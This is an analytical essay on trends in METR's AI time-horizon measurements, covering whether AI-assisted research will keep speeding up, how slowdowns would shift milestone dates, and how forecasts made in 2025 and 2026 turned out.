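A one-time speed-up in research labour, even a very large one, raises the pace only temporarily, because researchers find the easier improvements sooner and then face harder ones. Before AI helped much with research, growth in staff and compute offset this difficulty and kept progress steady. Cotra points out that a faster pace needs faster growth in these inputs, and companies can't hire people quickly enough to provide it.

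Suppose experimental compute grows fourfold a year and research staff 1.6-fold, and that algorithms improve in proportion to research effort divided by some power of the algorithms' current quality. If AI suddenly makes labour four times as productive but raises productivity no further, algorithms at first improve twice as fast as before, but a year later only about 25% faster. The gains remain, but most of the increase in pace has gone, as in the mean reversion described earlier.

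In this example, AI's multiple on human labour would have to grow about 6.4-fold every year to keep algorithmic progress at twice its old rate. The multiple that Anthropic's staff report has grown about that fast, from four in April to 12 in early November. The faster pace can continue for now if those reports are even roughly right about the growth, but it should already be starting to fall if they mostly reflect enthusiasm.

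The tasks that AI still does badly could stall the growth. In the January note on the limits of time horizons, METR's Thomas Kwa warns that doubling a horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix. An AI that can run experiments but can't choose good ones would leave a growing share of the remaining work to people.

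Davidson considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate without limit. Davidson has become much more confident in the first stage of the loop and slightly more confident in the third, but still considers either outcome possible. This is consistent with Tadepalli's model, in which the acceleration sustained itself in 49% of simulations. Even without a self-sustaining loop, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

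Most of the evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic. Google reported in October that it had seen no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. If the speedup is happening at only one company, the pace at the frontier depends on that company's lead and on how fast it chooses to proceed.

### An AI with no limit on task length

The other argument for a faster pace concerns the time horizon itself and would apply even if AI contributed nothing to research:

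1. An AI that succeeded more than half the time on tasks of every length would have an infinite 50% horizon.
2. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals is still finite on any given date.
3. If developers ever build such an AI, growth in the horizon must therefore become faster than exponential first.

Kwa calls this a good argument, but it is hard to apply because it doesn't establish when the change will happen or how sharp it will be. In a simple model of superexponential growth, each doubling takes a fixed fraction d of the time the previous one took. If the next doubling takes T months, the horizon becomes infinite after T / (1 − d) months. The table uses a T of 3.6 months.

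| Each doubling compared with the last | Months for 5 doublings | Months for 20 doublings | Months until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 18 | 72 | Never |
| 5% shorter | 16 | 46 | 72 |
| 10% shorter | 15 | 32 | 36 |
| 20% shorter | 12 | 18 | 18 |

The first three rows differ by only about three months for a milestone five doublings away, but their forecasts for the next decade are completely different. Current data can't show which is right. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the doubling time would fall from 3.6 to about 2.9 months after four doublings, and one-year fits are far too noisy to detect that. Kwa cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that has a parameter for how the difficulty of successive doublings changes. Varying that parameter alone across plausible values moves the predicted arrival of the first AI the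 group would call an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

People who expect the curve to steepen soon usually also argue that tasks of several months call for the same skills as tasks of several weeks. In both, an AI has to plan, notice its mistakes and recover from them. They argue that once an AI can do this well enough to finish the shorter tasks, it should be able to handle the longer ones with little further training.

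A reader of Todd's essay objected that human careers don't work like this. A junior developer who can deliver a major feature in a few weeks with little supervision can't necessarily plan and lead a project with a million lines of code. Longer projects need additional skills, such as choosing a design when its weaknesses may take a year to appear. They also provide fewer examples to learn from, and feedback on each one takes longer to arrive.

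This is a good objection to expecting an early change, but it doesn't refute the original argument. Senior developers have learned the additional skills, and an AI that learned all of them would still have no finite horizon. But if every new length of task needs its own training, the horizon could go through many more doublings, at a steady or slowing pace, before the curve steepens.

The first premise also requires AI to do more than match human performance across the board. Human experts fail more often on longer tasks, and METR calculates task lengths only from successful attempts. An AI exactly as reliable as METR's testers could therefore have a finite 50% horizon, at the length where the testers fail half the time. To have an infinite horizon, it would need to be more reliable than the testers on very long tasks.

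Horizons of months or years may not have a clear meaning. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects of that length involve working with other people. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a person's job for three years alone, or only with the feedback a manager would normally give. METR can't tell from its measurements, because none of its tasks have an AI work back and forth with a person. Two reasonable ways of choosing long tasks could also give quite different trends, and one might steepen while the other stayed straight.

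## How a slowdown moves milestone dates

Nobody can yet say whether the pace will fall back, but it is easy to work out how much a fall would matter. Suppose a time horizon is N doublings short of a threshold and completes k of them before the slowdown starts. Without a slowdown, all N take the fast doubling time. With one, the last N − k take the slow doubling time instead, so

delay = doublings still to go when the slowdown starts × (slow doubling time − fast doubling time)

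If the doubling time lengthens from 3.6 months (about 110 days) to METR's long-run 196 days, each remaining doubling takes 86 extra days. A threshold half a doubling away then arrives six weeks later than at the fast pace, and a threshold ten doublings away arrives more than two years later.

### An illustration starting from 12 hours

The next table is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts with a 50% horizon of 12 hours on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The fast pace comes from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). A working year is 2,000 hours.

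| Scenario | One-month horizon (167 hours) | One-year horizon (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast throughout | Late March 2027 | April 2028 |
| From January 2027, the excess over the slow pace halves every year | End of March 2027 | August 2028 |
| Doublings per year fall evenly to the slow pace during 2027 | Early April 2027 | December 2028 |
| Sudden slip at the end of 2026 | Early June 2027 | May 2029 |
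| Slow throughout | February 2028 | January 2030 |

The one-month horizon is 3.8 doublings from the start, and the one-year horizon is 7.4. At the fast pace, three doublings are complete by the end of 2026. A sudden slowdown at that point affects only the last 0.8 of a doubling before the one-month horizon and delays that milestone by 68 days. It affects 4.4 doublings before the one-year horizon and delays that milestone by just over 12 months.

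A gradual slowdown delays milestones less than a sudden one that starts on the same day. If the number of doublings per year falls in a straight line during 2027, every milestone after 2027 arrives on the same date as it would after a sudden slowdown in the middle of that year. A forecaster who expects a gradual slowdown can therefore use the simple formula with the midpoint as the slowdown date. Each month the slowdown is delayed brings the milestones after it forward by about 24 days, because a month of fast growth covers what would take 54 days at the slow pace.

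### If the starting level is wrong

The 12-hour starting point is uncertain. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR put the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 at 2.3 times its point estimate, down from 4.4 times with the old tasks. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human times could also move horizons by a factor of 2.3. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which take 4.3 months at the fast pace and 7.7 months at the slow one.

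Uncertainty about the starting level affects the date of the one-month horizon more than the slip at the end of 2026 does. In the sudden-slip scenario, that date is November 2026 if the true starting level was 2.3 times higher than assumed, and January 2028 if it was 2.3 times lower. The same uncertainty moves the date of the one-year horizon by about eight months in either direction, which is less than the year added by the slip.

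Some evidence suggests that 12 hours is too high. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a big jump at the start of 2026, based on an unreliable measurement, and excluding METR's public tasks lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 to about seven hours. Later results also fit a lower starting point better. Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached 74 hours by the day METR published its update if it started at 12 hours, and about 44 if it started at seven.

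The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks and the models came out before the update did. But suppose the horizon was 40 hours on 20 November 2026. At the fast pace, it reaches one month in early July 2027 and one year in late July 2028, about three months later than in the table. If the pace slows at the end of December, those dates become November 2027 and October 2029. The slowdown then delays the one-month horizon by almost five months instead of two, because more of the doublings happen after it begins.

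### METR's dates from March 2025

METR's first published extrapolation was also sensitive to the doubling time. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended the 2019–2025 trend and forecast, with 80% confidence, that AI would reach a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031, with a central estimate of late 2029. When they extended only the 2024–2025 trend, half the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028. In a later version of the paper, the dates in both forecasts are a few months earlier.

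They got these ranges by altering their data 10,000 times for each source of error. They resampled the tasks, the attempts and the models, changed how the fit weighted tasks, and multiplied the human times by random factors. The choice of tasks and chance variation in individual attempts contributed most of the spread.

The gap between the two forecasts is about what the slip formula gives. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes, which is 7.6 doublings short of 167 hours. The doubling times were 212 and 104 days, so the difference should be about 27 months. The 80% interval around the long-trend forecast for either pace was about two years wide, so choosing between two trends fitted to the same data moved the central date by more than the width of that interval.

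### Combining a fast and a slow scenario

A forecaster who gives even odds to the fast and slow paces might want a single doubling time. Averaging the two doubling times, 3.6 and 6.4 months, gives 5.0 months. Averaging the growth rates, 3.33 and 1.86 doublings a year, gives 2.60 a year, or one doubling every 4.6 months.

The average doubling time depends on which quantity is averaged across the two scenarios. A threshold ten doublings away takes 36 months to reach in one scenario and 64 in the other, so the average wait is 50 months, or 5.0 months per doubling. After five years, the horizon has doubled 16.7 times or 9.3 times. The average is 13, or one doubling every 4.6 months. The average horizon in hours comes mostly from the fast scenario. Over two years, the horizon grows 102-fold or 13-fold, and the average, 57-fold, corresponds to a doubling time of 4.1 months.

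A safer method is to work out a range of dates for each scenario and then combine the ranges, weighted by how likely each scenario is. The combined distribution may have two peaks. If two scenarios are equally likely and their dates have normal errors with the same standard deviation, there are two peaks whenever the central dates are more than two standard deviations apart. If each scenario's date has a standard deviation of five months, the distribution for the one-year horizon peaks near April 2028 and January 2030. The average date is March 2029, but that month is about a fifth as likely as either peak.

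The median can also be misleading, because a modest change in the probability given to the fast scenario moves it by 11 months, from September 2028 at 60% to August 2029 at 40%. For the one-month horizon, by contrast, the dates under the fast scenario and the sudden slip at the end of 2026 differ by only about two months, and their combined distribution has a single peak.

New measurements can distinguish "fast throughout" from "slow throughout" fairly quickly, since the two lines move apart by almost one and a half doublings a year. But "fast throughout" and a future slip imply the same measurements until the slip date, so forecasters have to use arguments about causes to set the odds between them.

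### Slowing down before or after AI speeds up research

This section has so far assumed that a slowdown, once it starts, is permanent. But if AI begins to speed up research substantially at some level of ability, a slowdown before that level would also delay the speedup. Kwa and colleagues thought substantial automation of AI research was likely once horizons reached tens of hours, and that it would shorten the remaining time to a one-month horizon.

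Suppose such a threshold exists and that crossing it restores the fast pace. Only the doublings between the start of the slowdown and the threshold are then slow:

delay = doublings from the start of the slowdown to the threshold × (slow doubling time − fast doubling time)

In the 12-hour illustration, with a threshold at 167 hours, a slip at the end of 2026 would delay the one-year horizon by 68 days instead of more than 12 months. A slip after late March 2027 would not delay it at all. If the threshold were at 2,000 hours, the full 12-month delay would remain. So a forecaster who believes in such a threshold needs to know whether the fast pace will last long enough to reach it.

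The assumption that automation fully restores the pace is optimistic. If the slowdown came from a shortage of compute, automated researchers would also be short of compute for experiments. And if the slowdown pushed the threshold past 2028, when slower compute growth may begin to delay progress, the two delays could add up.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) explores what happens when automation and slower growth in inputs overlap. In this model by Thomas Kwa, AI can do a share f of research tasks and people do the rest, which multiplies their labour on the remaining tasks by

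1 / (1 − f)

Kwa estimated that f, the automated share, was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which gives a multiple between 1.3 and 2. The multiple reaches 100 when f is 99%. In the model, f rises along an S-curve as effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) grows. The model assumes that research staff double every year until 2029 and then grow by only 10% a year, and that compute growth also slows. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation in 2032.

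The model's assumptions are mostly cautious. AI never does all of the work, and the model has no built-in acceleration of the time horizon. The date depends most on how much effective compute it takes to automate more tasks, and on how quickly software improvements become harder to find. Kwa had little data for either and spent about 15 hours on the project. Testing the model against past years probably wouldn't help, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

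### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project uses a larger model than Kwa's, with 33 parameters instead of eight. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* introduced the larger model in December 2025 and forecasts several milestones. The earliest is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff.

The original version worked in three steps:

1. Extend METR's trend to the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need.
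2. Convert that horizon into the effective compute needed to reach it.
3. Simulate how fast effective compute grows as companies add chips and staff and as AI does more of the coding.

A slowdown in compute or hiring delays the milestone, while automation brings it forward. After the Automated Coder, the model also tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

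One input is the horizon's present doubling time, which the forecasters choose by judgement. Their median was initially 5.5 months. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo then cut it to 4 months and Eli Lifland to 4.5, mainly because METR's new tasks gave a steeper trend and newer models stayed on it. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

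Running the slip formula in reverse shows why a small change in the doubling time has such a large effect. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which is 12.3 doublings short of three working years. If the doubling time is constant, shortening it by 1.5 months would bring the date forward by 18 months. Lowering the required horizon to one working year removes 1.6 doublings, which would bring the date forward another six months. Kokotajlo's median moved by somewhat less than this 24-month total, as we would expect in a model where later doublings are faster than earlier ones.

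### How the difficulty of each doubling changes the delay

The model's most contentious setting is how much quicker those later doublings become. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's version put the Automated Coder in 2029. Switching to a pure exponential, in which every doubling is equally hard, delayed it by five years to 2034 at the original doubling time. A pure exponential with a doubling time of about four months gave 2030, so under that curve, whether the fast pace lasted made a four-year difference.

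Kwa considers the model much too sensitive to this setting, because time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to pin it down.

The setting also changes the cost of a slip. If each doubling takes a fraction d of the time the last one took, at either pace, the n doublings still to go count for less:

delay = (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d) × (slow doubling time − fast doubling time)

Here the two doubling times are those of the next doubling. If d is 0.9, twelve remaining doublings take as long as 7.2 doublings at the next doubling's pace, and no number of doublings takes longer than ten at that pace. A slip from 3.6 months to 196 days could then delay even an infinite horizon by at most 2.4 years, whereas under purely exponential growth the delay keeps growing with the number of doublings remaining. People who expect superexponential growth therefore have less reason to worry that a slip would upset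 their forecasts for distant milestones.

### Replacing the time horizon with uplift

By August 2026 the forecasters had largely stopped relying on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of one means no help. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

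A slowdown delays a milestone less when fewer doublings remain. Lengthening the doubling time by three months delays the Automated Coder, which is only a few doublings away, by 13 months. The same change would delay an 80% horizon of one year, which is 10.7 doublings from Opus 4.6's, by 32 months.

The weakness of this measure is that its starting level is uncertain. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in an April survey. If the other two estimates stay the same, the forecast date for the Automated Coder is September 2027 with an uplift of 4 and May 2030 with an uplift of 1.04.

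The forecasters also used a third method, based on AI companies' revenue. Each forecaster weighted and combined the three methods' results, then adjusted the outcome by judgement. The table shows when each expected an Automated Coder, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
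| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The late tails are long because a date can become decades later if progress stalls, but it can't become earlier than the present. Lifland's 10% date is less than three years before the median, while the 90% date is 40 years after it.

### The November 2026 update

Three months later the forecasts moved sharply, after METR reported on Anthropic's progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's findings to mean that AI had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

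The forecasters kept the model's settings and discarded every simulation that did not match the 1.7-fold speed-up. In the remaining simulations, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would make human AI researchers obsolete, was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 moved the median later, because most of those simulations had faster growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027, and they put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

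One of the simpler methods extends the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line. If the recent pace lasts for about another year, this method gives a date before the end of 2027, even without further acceleration. A slowdown starting in mid-2027 would have little time to delay that date.

The filtered model deserves less weight than its precise median suggests. When an event to which a model assigned less than a 4% chance seems to happen, the model may be wrong, and the few simulations that match may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model but reached no firm conclusions. The result also depends heavily on METR's assessment. If the total speed-up were near 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution could only be small.

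### Deliberate slowdowns

The same model also gives estimates for voluntary delays. Dario Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

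Like a longer doubling time, a waiting period that applies to each new model delays distant milestones more than near ones, because the delays add up. A single pause causes only one delay, which can be much shorter than the pause itself. Lifland's modelling suggests that delaying one pre-training run by six weeks, while research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

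## How forecasts made in 2025 and 2026 turned out

A forecast of a time horizon can miss because the forecaster assumed the wrong doubling time or started from the wrong horizon. Counted in doublings, the two errors add up:

log₂(actual / predicted) = error in the starting level + error in the doublings since then

When METR revises the starting model's horizon, the first term is known and the rest of the miss comes from the pace.

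The best recent reading for scoring the 2026 forecasts is the 40 hours on 20 November 2026 that Faisal suggested. It is a round number from a new set of tasks, so a small miss is weak evidence against a forecast.

### Too fast for 2025

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, in April 2025. One of its charts showed the 80% horizon on a superexponential curve. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported GPT-5's results on LessWrong that August. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and the previous record was 20. A reader pointed out that the curve in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of the year. Another reader added that, to match the scenario, a model had to score 85% on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, by the end of August, and the best model had 75%.

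No model reached the curve that year. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon at the end of 2025, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That is 3.2 doublings short of four hours. The 50% horizon is usually five times the 80% horizon, though a few failures on easy tasks can change that ratio. At the usual ratio, Opus 4.5 would have had an 80% horizon of 58 minutes, still two doublings short.

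The forecast was wrong about the pace. Going from o3's 20 minutes in April to four hours in December would have required a doubling every two and a half months.

By another measure, the same scenario now looks too slow. Mowshowitz says the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. Naam, however, calculates that the scenario's 80% horizon is 111 times as long as the one OpenAI sees in its own research work, although impossible requests could account for much of that gap.

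### Greenblatt's forecast of a partial slowdown

Ryan Greenblatt had also expected more progress in 2025. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt recalls thinking that a horizon of eight hours by August 2025 was plausible. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings lower.

Greenblatt measured doubling times of about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. The faster pace of 2025 could have come from a single jump when o3 was released, after which growth returned to near its old rate. Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years. At that pace, the horizon would reach two weeks (80 working hours) around the start of 2028.

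At that pace, the time horizon would have grown from GPT-5's 137 minutes to 15.5 hours by 20 November 2026. The measured horizon was 40 hours, which is 1.4 doublings higher. About 0.6 of those doublings came from METR's revised tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon to 214 minutes, and about 0.7 came from faster growth than forecast. Between GPT-5 and the November measurement, the horizon doubled about every 135 days. Greenblatt measured the 2025 pace correctly but wrongly expected it to slow.

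The forecast date for a two-week horizon will probably be wrong too. Two working weeks is one doubling from 40 hours, so the horizon should get there in March 2027 at the recent pace, and in June even if it doubles only every 196 days, as it used to. Greenblatt also gave a 25% chance that the 80% horizon would reach one month by the start of 2028. This could still happen but looks difficult. If the 80% horizon is now a tenth to a fifth of the 50% horizon, it would have to double every 75 to 93 days to reach one month in time.

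Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3. METR then found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. If AI is responsible for 80% of that acceleration, it sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8. At the low end of METR's interval, the factor would be 1.24, which is within Greenblatt's range, so the forecast looks too low but isn't clearly refuted.

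Greenblatt's longer-term forecasts moved up and down with these results. He put the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 at about 25% at the beginning of 2025 and at 15% after GPT-5. A post published by Redwood Research in 2026 gave a new estimate of just under 30%. The post also predicts that by the end of 2026, AIs will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. METR's suite can't test this prediction, because its tasks are more varied and far shorter.

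### Cotra's forecast and its retraction

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the historical trend implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised this somewhat because the recent pace might be faster.

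For the time horizon to grow from Claude Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours by the end of the year, it would have to double every 174 days. To reach Cotra's 80th percentile, it would have to double every 132 days. Two weeks after the forecast, METR (2026) published a post-2023 doubling time of 131 days, which put its estimate of the recent pace near the fast end of Cotra's range.

Cotra withdrew the forecast on 5 March. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, since few tasks were that long and many of their lengths were guesses. Cotra found the results on individual tasks more persuasive. Of 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra no longer thought it plausible that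 agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

The January forecast's median was too low, mostly because the time horizon has grown faster than forecast. The 40-hour measurement is already 0.7 doublings above the median, and METR's small upward revision of Opus 4.5 explains only 0.15 of the 0.7. Since Opus 4.5, the horizon has doubled about every 124 days.

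The March guess looks too high, apparently because it started from too high a level. Going from 12 hours to 100 by the end of December requires a doubling every 108 days, close to the 3.6 months in METR's latest update. But without METR's public tasks, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of only about seven hours, and the same pace from that level gives 59 hours at the end of the year. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from the 40 hours measured in November, it will be about 52 hours at the end of the year.

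Which forecast was more accurate depends on which estimate is used. Measured in doublings, the January forecast of 24 hours and the retraction's 100 hours are equally far from 49 hours. An estimate of 40 hours therefore favours the January forecast, while the 57 hours or more implied by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would favour the retraction.

Cotra also forecast the ECI itself, with a median of 169 for the end of 2026. The record in January was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. When Lee reported a new record of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Cotra's forecast looked about right or slightly high. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, five points above the median, which made the forecast clearly too low.

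### A poll and some prediction markets

Groups' forecasts were no better than Cotra's. In late 2025, when the record horizon was still 2 hours 42 minutes, someone informally polled METR's staff about what the record would be at the end of 2026. On average, 12 people gave a 68% chance that it would be above 16 hours, and 10 people gave a 29% chance that it would be above 32 hours. The answers were conditional on METR still reporting a comparable measure. Together they imply a median of a little over 20 hours, or a doubling about every 140 days from the record at the time.

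Comments on Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, a prediction market that uses play money, quote the results. On 1 February 2026, its traders gave a 53% chance to a horizon above 20 hours and 14% to one above 40. Their median of just over 20 hours implies a doubling about every 207 days from Opus 4.5's revised horizon. That matches the historical pace, though METR had published much faster recent ones three days earlier. Some of the traders' caution may have been about METR's ability to measure long horizons, because the market pays out on METR's figure.

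The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The table averages the scores for the 16-hour and 32-hour thresholds. Cotra's probabilities are interpolated from the published percentiles.

| Forecast | Above 16 hours | Above 32 hours | Brier score if the horizon is 40 hours | Brier score if it is 25 hours |
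|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff, late 2025 | 68% | 29% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 77% | 32% | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Manifold, February 2026 | 71% | 23% | 0.34 | 0.07 |

With the threshold at 40 hours, all three scored slightly worse than a coin toss. At 25 hours, all three would have scored well, and the market would have scored best instead of worst. The results at both thresholds depend on one number, so these scores are very little evidence of who forecasts well.

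Traders reacted quickly to new measurements. On 22 February, two days after METR published the horizon of Opus 4.6, Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave a 90% chance of a horizon above 20 hours, and by June the chance was 96%. The 53% figure came from a different market with different traders, but Opus 4.6 probably caused most of the rise.

Some predictions are too vague to score. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser as saying that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026, but whether they did depends on the reliability required. Opus 4.6 had probably reached eight hours at 50% reliability by February. At 80% reliability, its time horizon was 70 minutes, and even at the recent pace that would have grown to only about three hours by July.

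### How much these forecasts can show

Most forecasts for 2025 predicted faster progress than occurred, while most for 2026 predicted slower progress. Cotra also overestimated nearly every benchmark score for 2025, then judged in August 2026 that a broader set of milestones, in areas such as mathematics and video games, was arriving 30% to 50% faster than the January forecasts had implied.

One explanation is that forecasters adjust their expectations to match the previous year's progress, so their forecasts always lag. Two years are far too few to establish that. The forecasts for 2026 also aren't independent tests, because they cover the same months and depend on the same few models. If Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 a few months later, or if METR had chosen slightly different long tasks, all of them would have looked more accurate.

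The market forecast and Cotra's median were both close to the historical pace, although faster recent estimates were available, and both turned out too low. This supports giving recent data more weight, but it is only one piece of evidence. METR's staff also guessed too low, but they expected a faster pace, and much of their error came from a starting record that Claude Opus 4.5 soon beat by 0.8 doublings.

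### The forecast of a return to seven months

The clearest prediction of a slowdown was published on LessWrong in February 2026. It estimated the current doubling time at about 3.5 months and predicted that progress would start to slow in 2026, with the doubling time returning to seven months in 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' compute. Even with that slowdown, two years at the faster pace would have left horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied, a gain equal to roughly two years of progress at the old pace.

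The first half of the prediction looks wrong, or at least late, since METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months. The second half can't be judged until the end of 2027. If the forecast is right, the horizon will grow a little over threefold during 2027, compared with almost elevenfold at 3.5 months per doubling.

The latest doubling time is weaker evidence against a slowdown than it seems, however, because a fitted line gives little weight to its final months. Suppose the line covers two years and the doubling time rose from 3.6 months to seven for the last six months. Those six months would get only 16% of the weight, so the fitted doubling time would rise to just 3.9 months. A slowdown that began in the summer of 2026 could easily go unnoticed in the November figure.

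### What would count as a slowdown

In late 2025, it was easy to mistake a few months of results for a slowdown. From o3 in April to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, the record horizon rose from 92 minutes to 162, a pace of one doubling in nearly nine months. One forum commenter extrapolated that pace to an eight-hour horizon in September 2026. But within a week of Codex-Max, Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 289 minutes, and Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026.

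A better test is to write down the fast trend line now and measure how far later models fall below it. The table starts from 40 hours on 20 November 2026.

| Date | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2027 | 125 hours | 76 hours |
| 20 November 2027 | 400 hours | 145 hours |

One model's measured horizon cannot settle the question by May. The two lines will be only a factor of 1.7 apart by then, and METR says that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Testing models on the same tasks cancels only part of that error.

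A reasonable rule is to call it a slowdown if growth since November 2026 is below 2.6 doublings a year (a doubling time of more than 4.6 months), which is halfway between the two paces. The rule would mistake one pace for the other about 25% of the time after six months and about 7% of the time after a year. These error rates assume that four frontier models come out each year, that they scatter around the trend by half a doubling, and that the starting level is uncertain by a quarter of a doubling. The models should come from more than one company, since one company's progress can slow when others' doesn't.

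A long gap without a new record isn't enough to show that growth has slowed. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, and sometimes much longer. It published a time horizon for Opus 4.6 after 15 days, but Gemini 3 Pro took 11 weeks. METR also skips some releases, and in August 2026 it still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If horizons kept growing at the fast pace, they would double 1.7 times during six months without a published record.

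METR also has to keep the same tasks or retest the older models, because another revision like the one in January 2026 could change the measured horizons by nearly as much as the two lines will differ by May.

Even a fixed suite may not work for horizons of several weeks. Cotra points out that people usually split a month of software work into smaller pieces, and that many projects of several months may be little more than collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then handle much longer projects by dividing them up, and its measured horizon could rise sharply without much change in its underlying ability. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team, rather than one person, would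 need. Anyone using that scale would have to recalculate both the old pace and the new one before concluding that progress had slowed.
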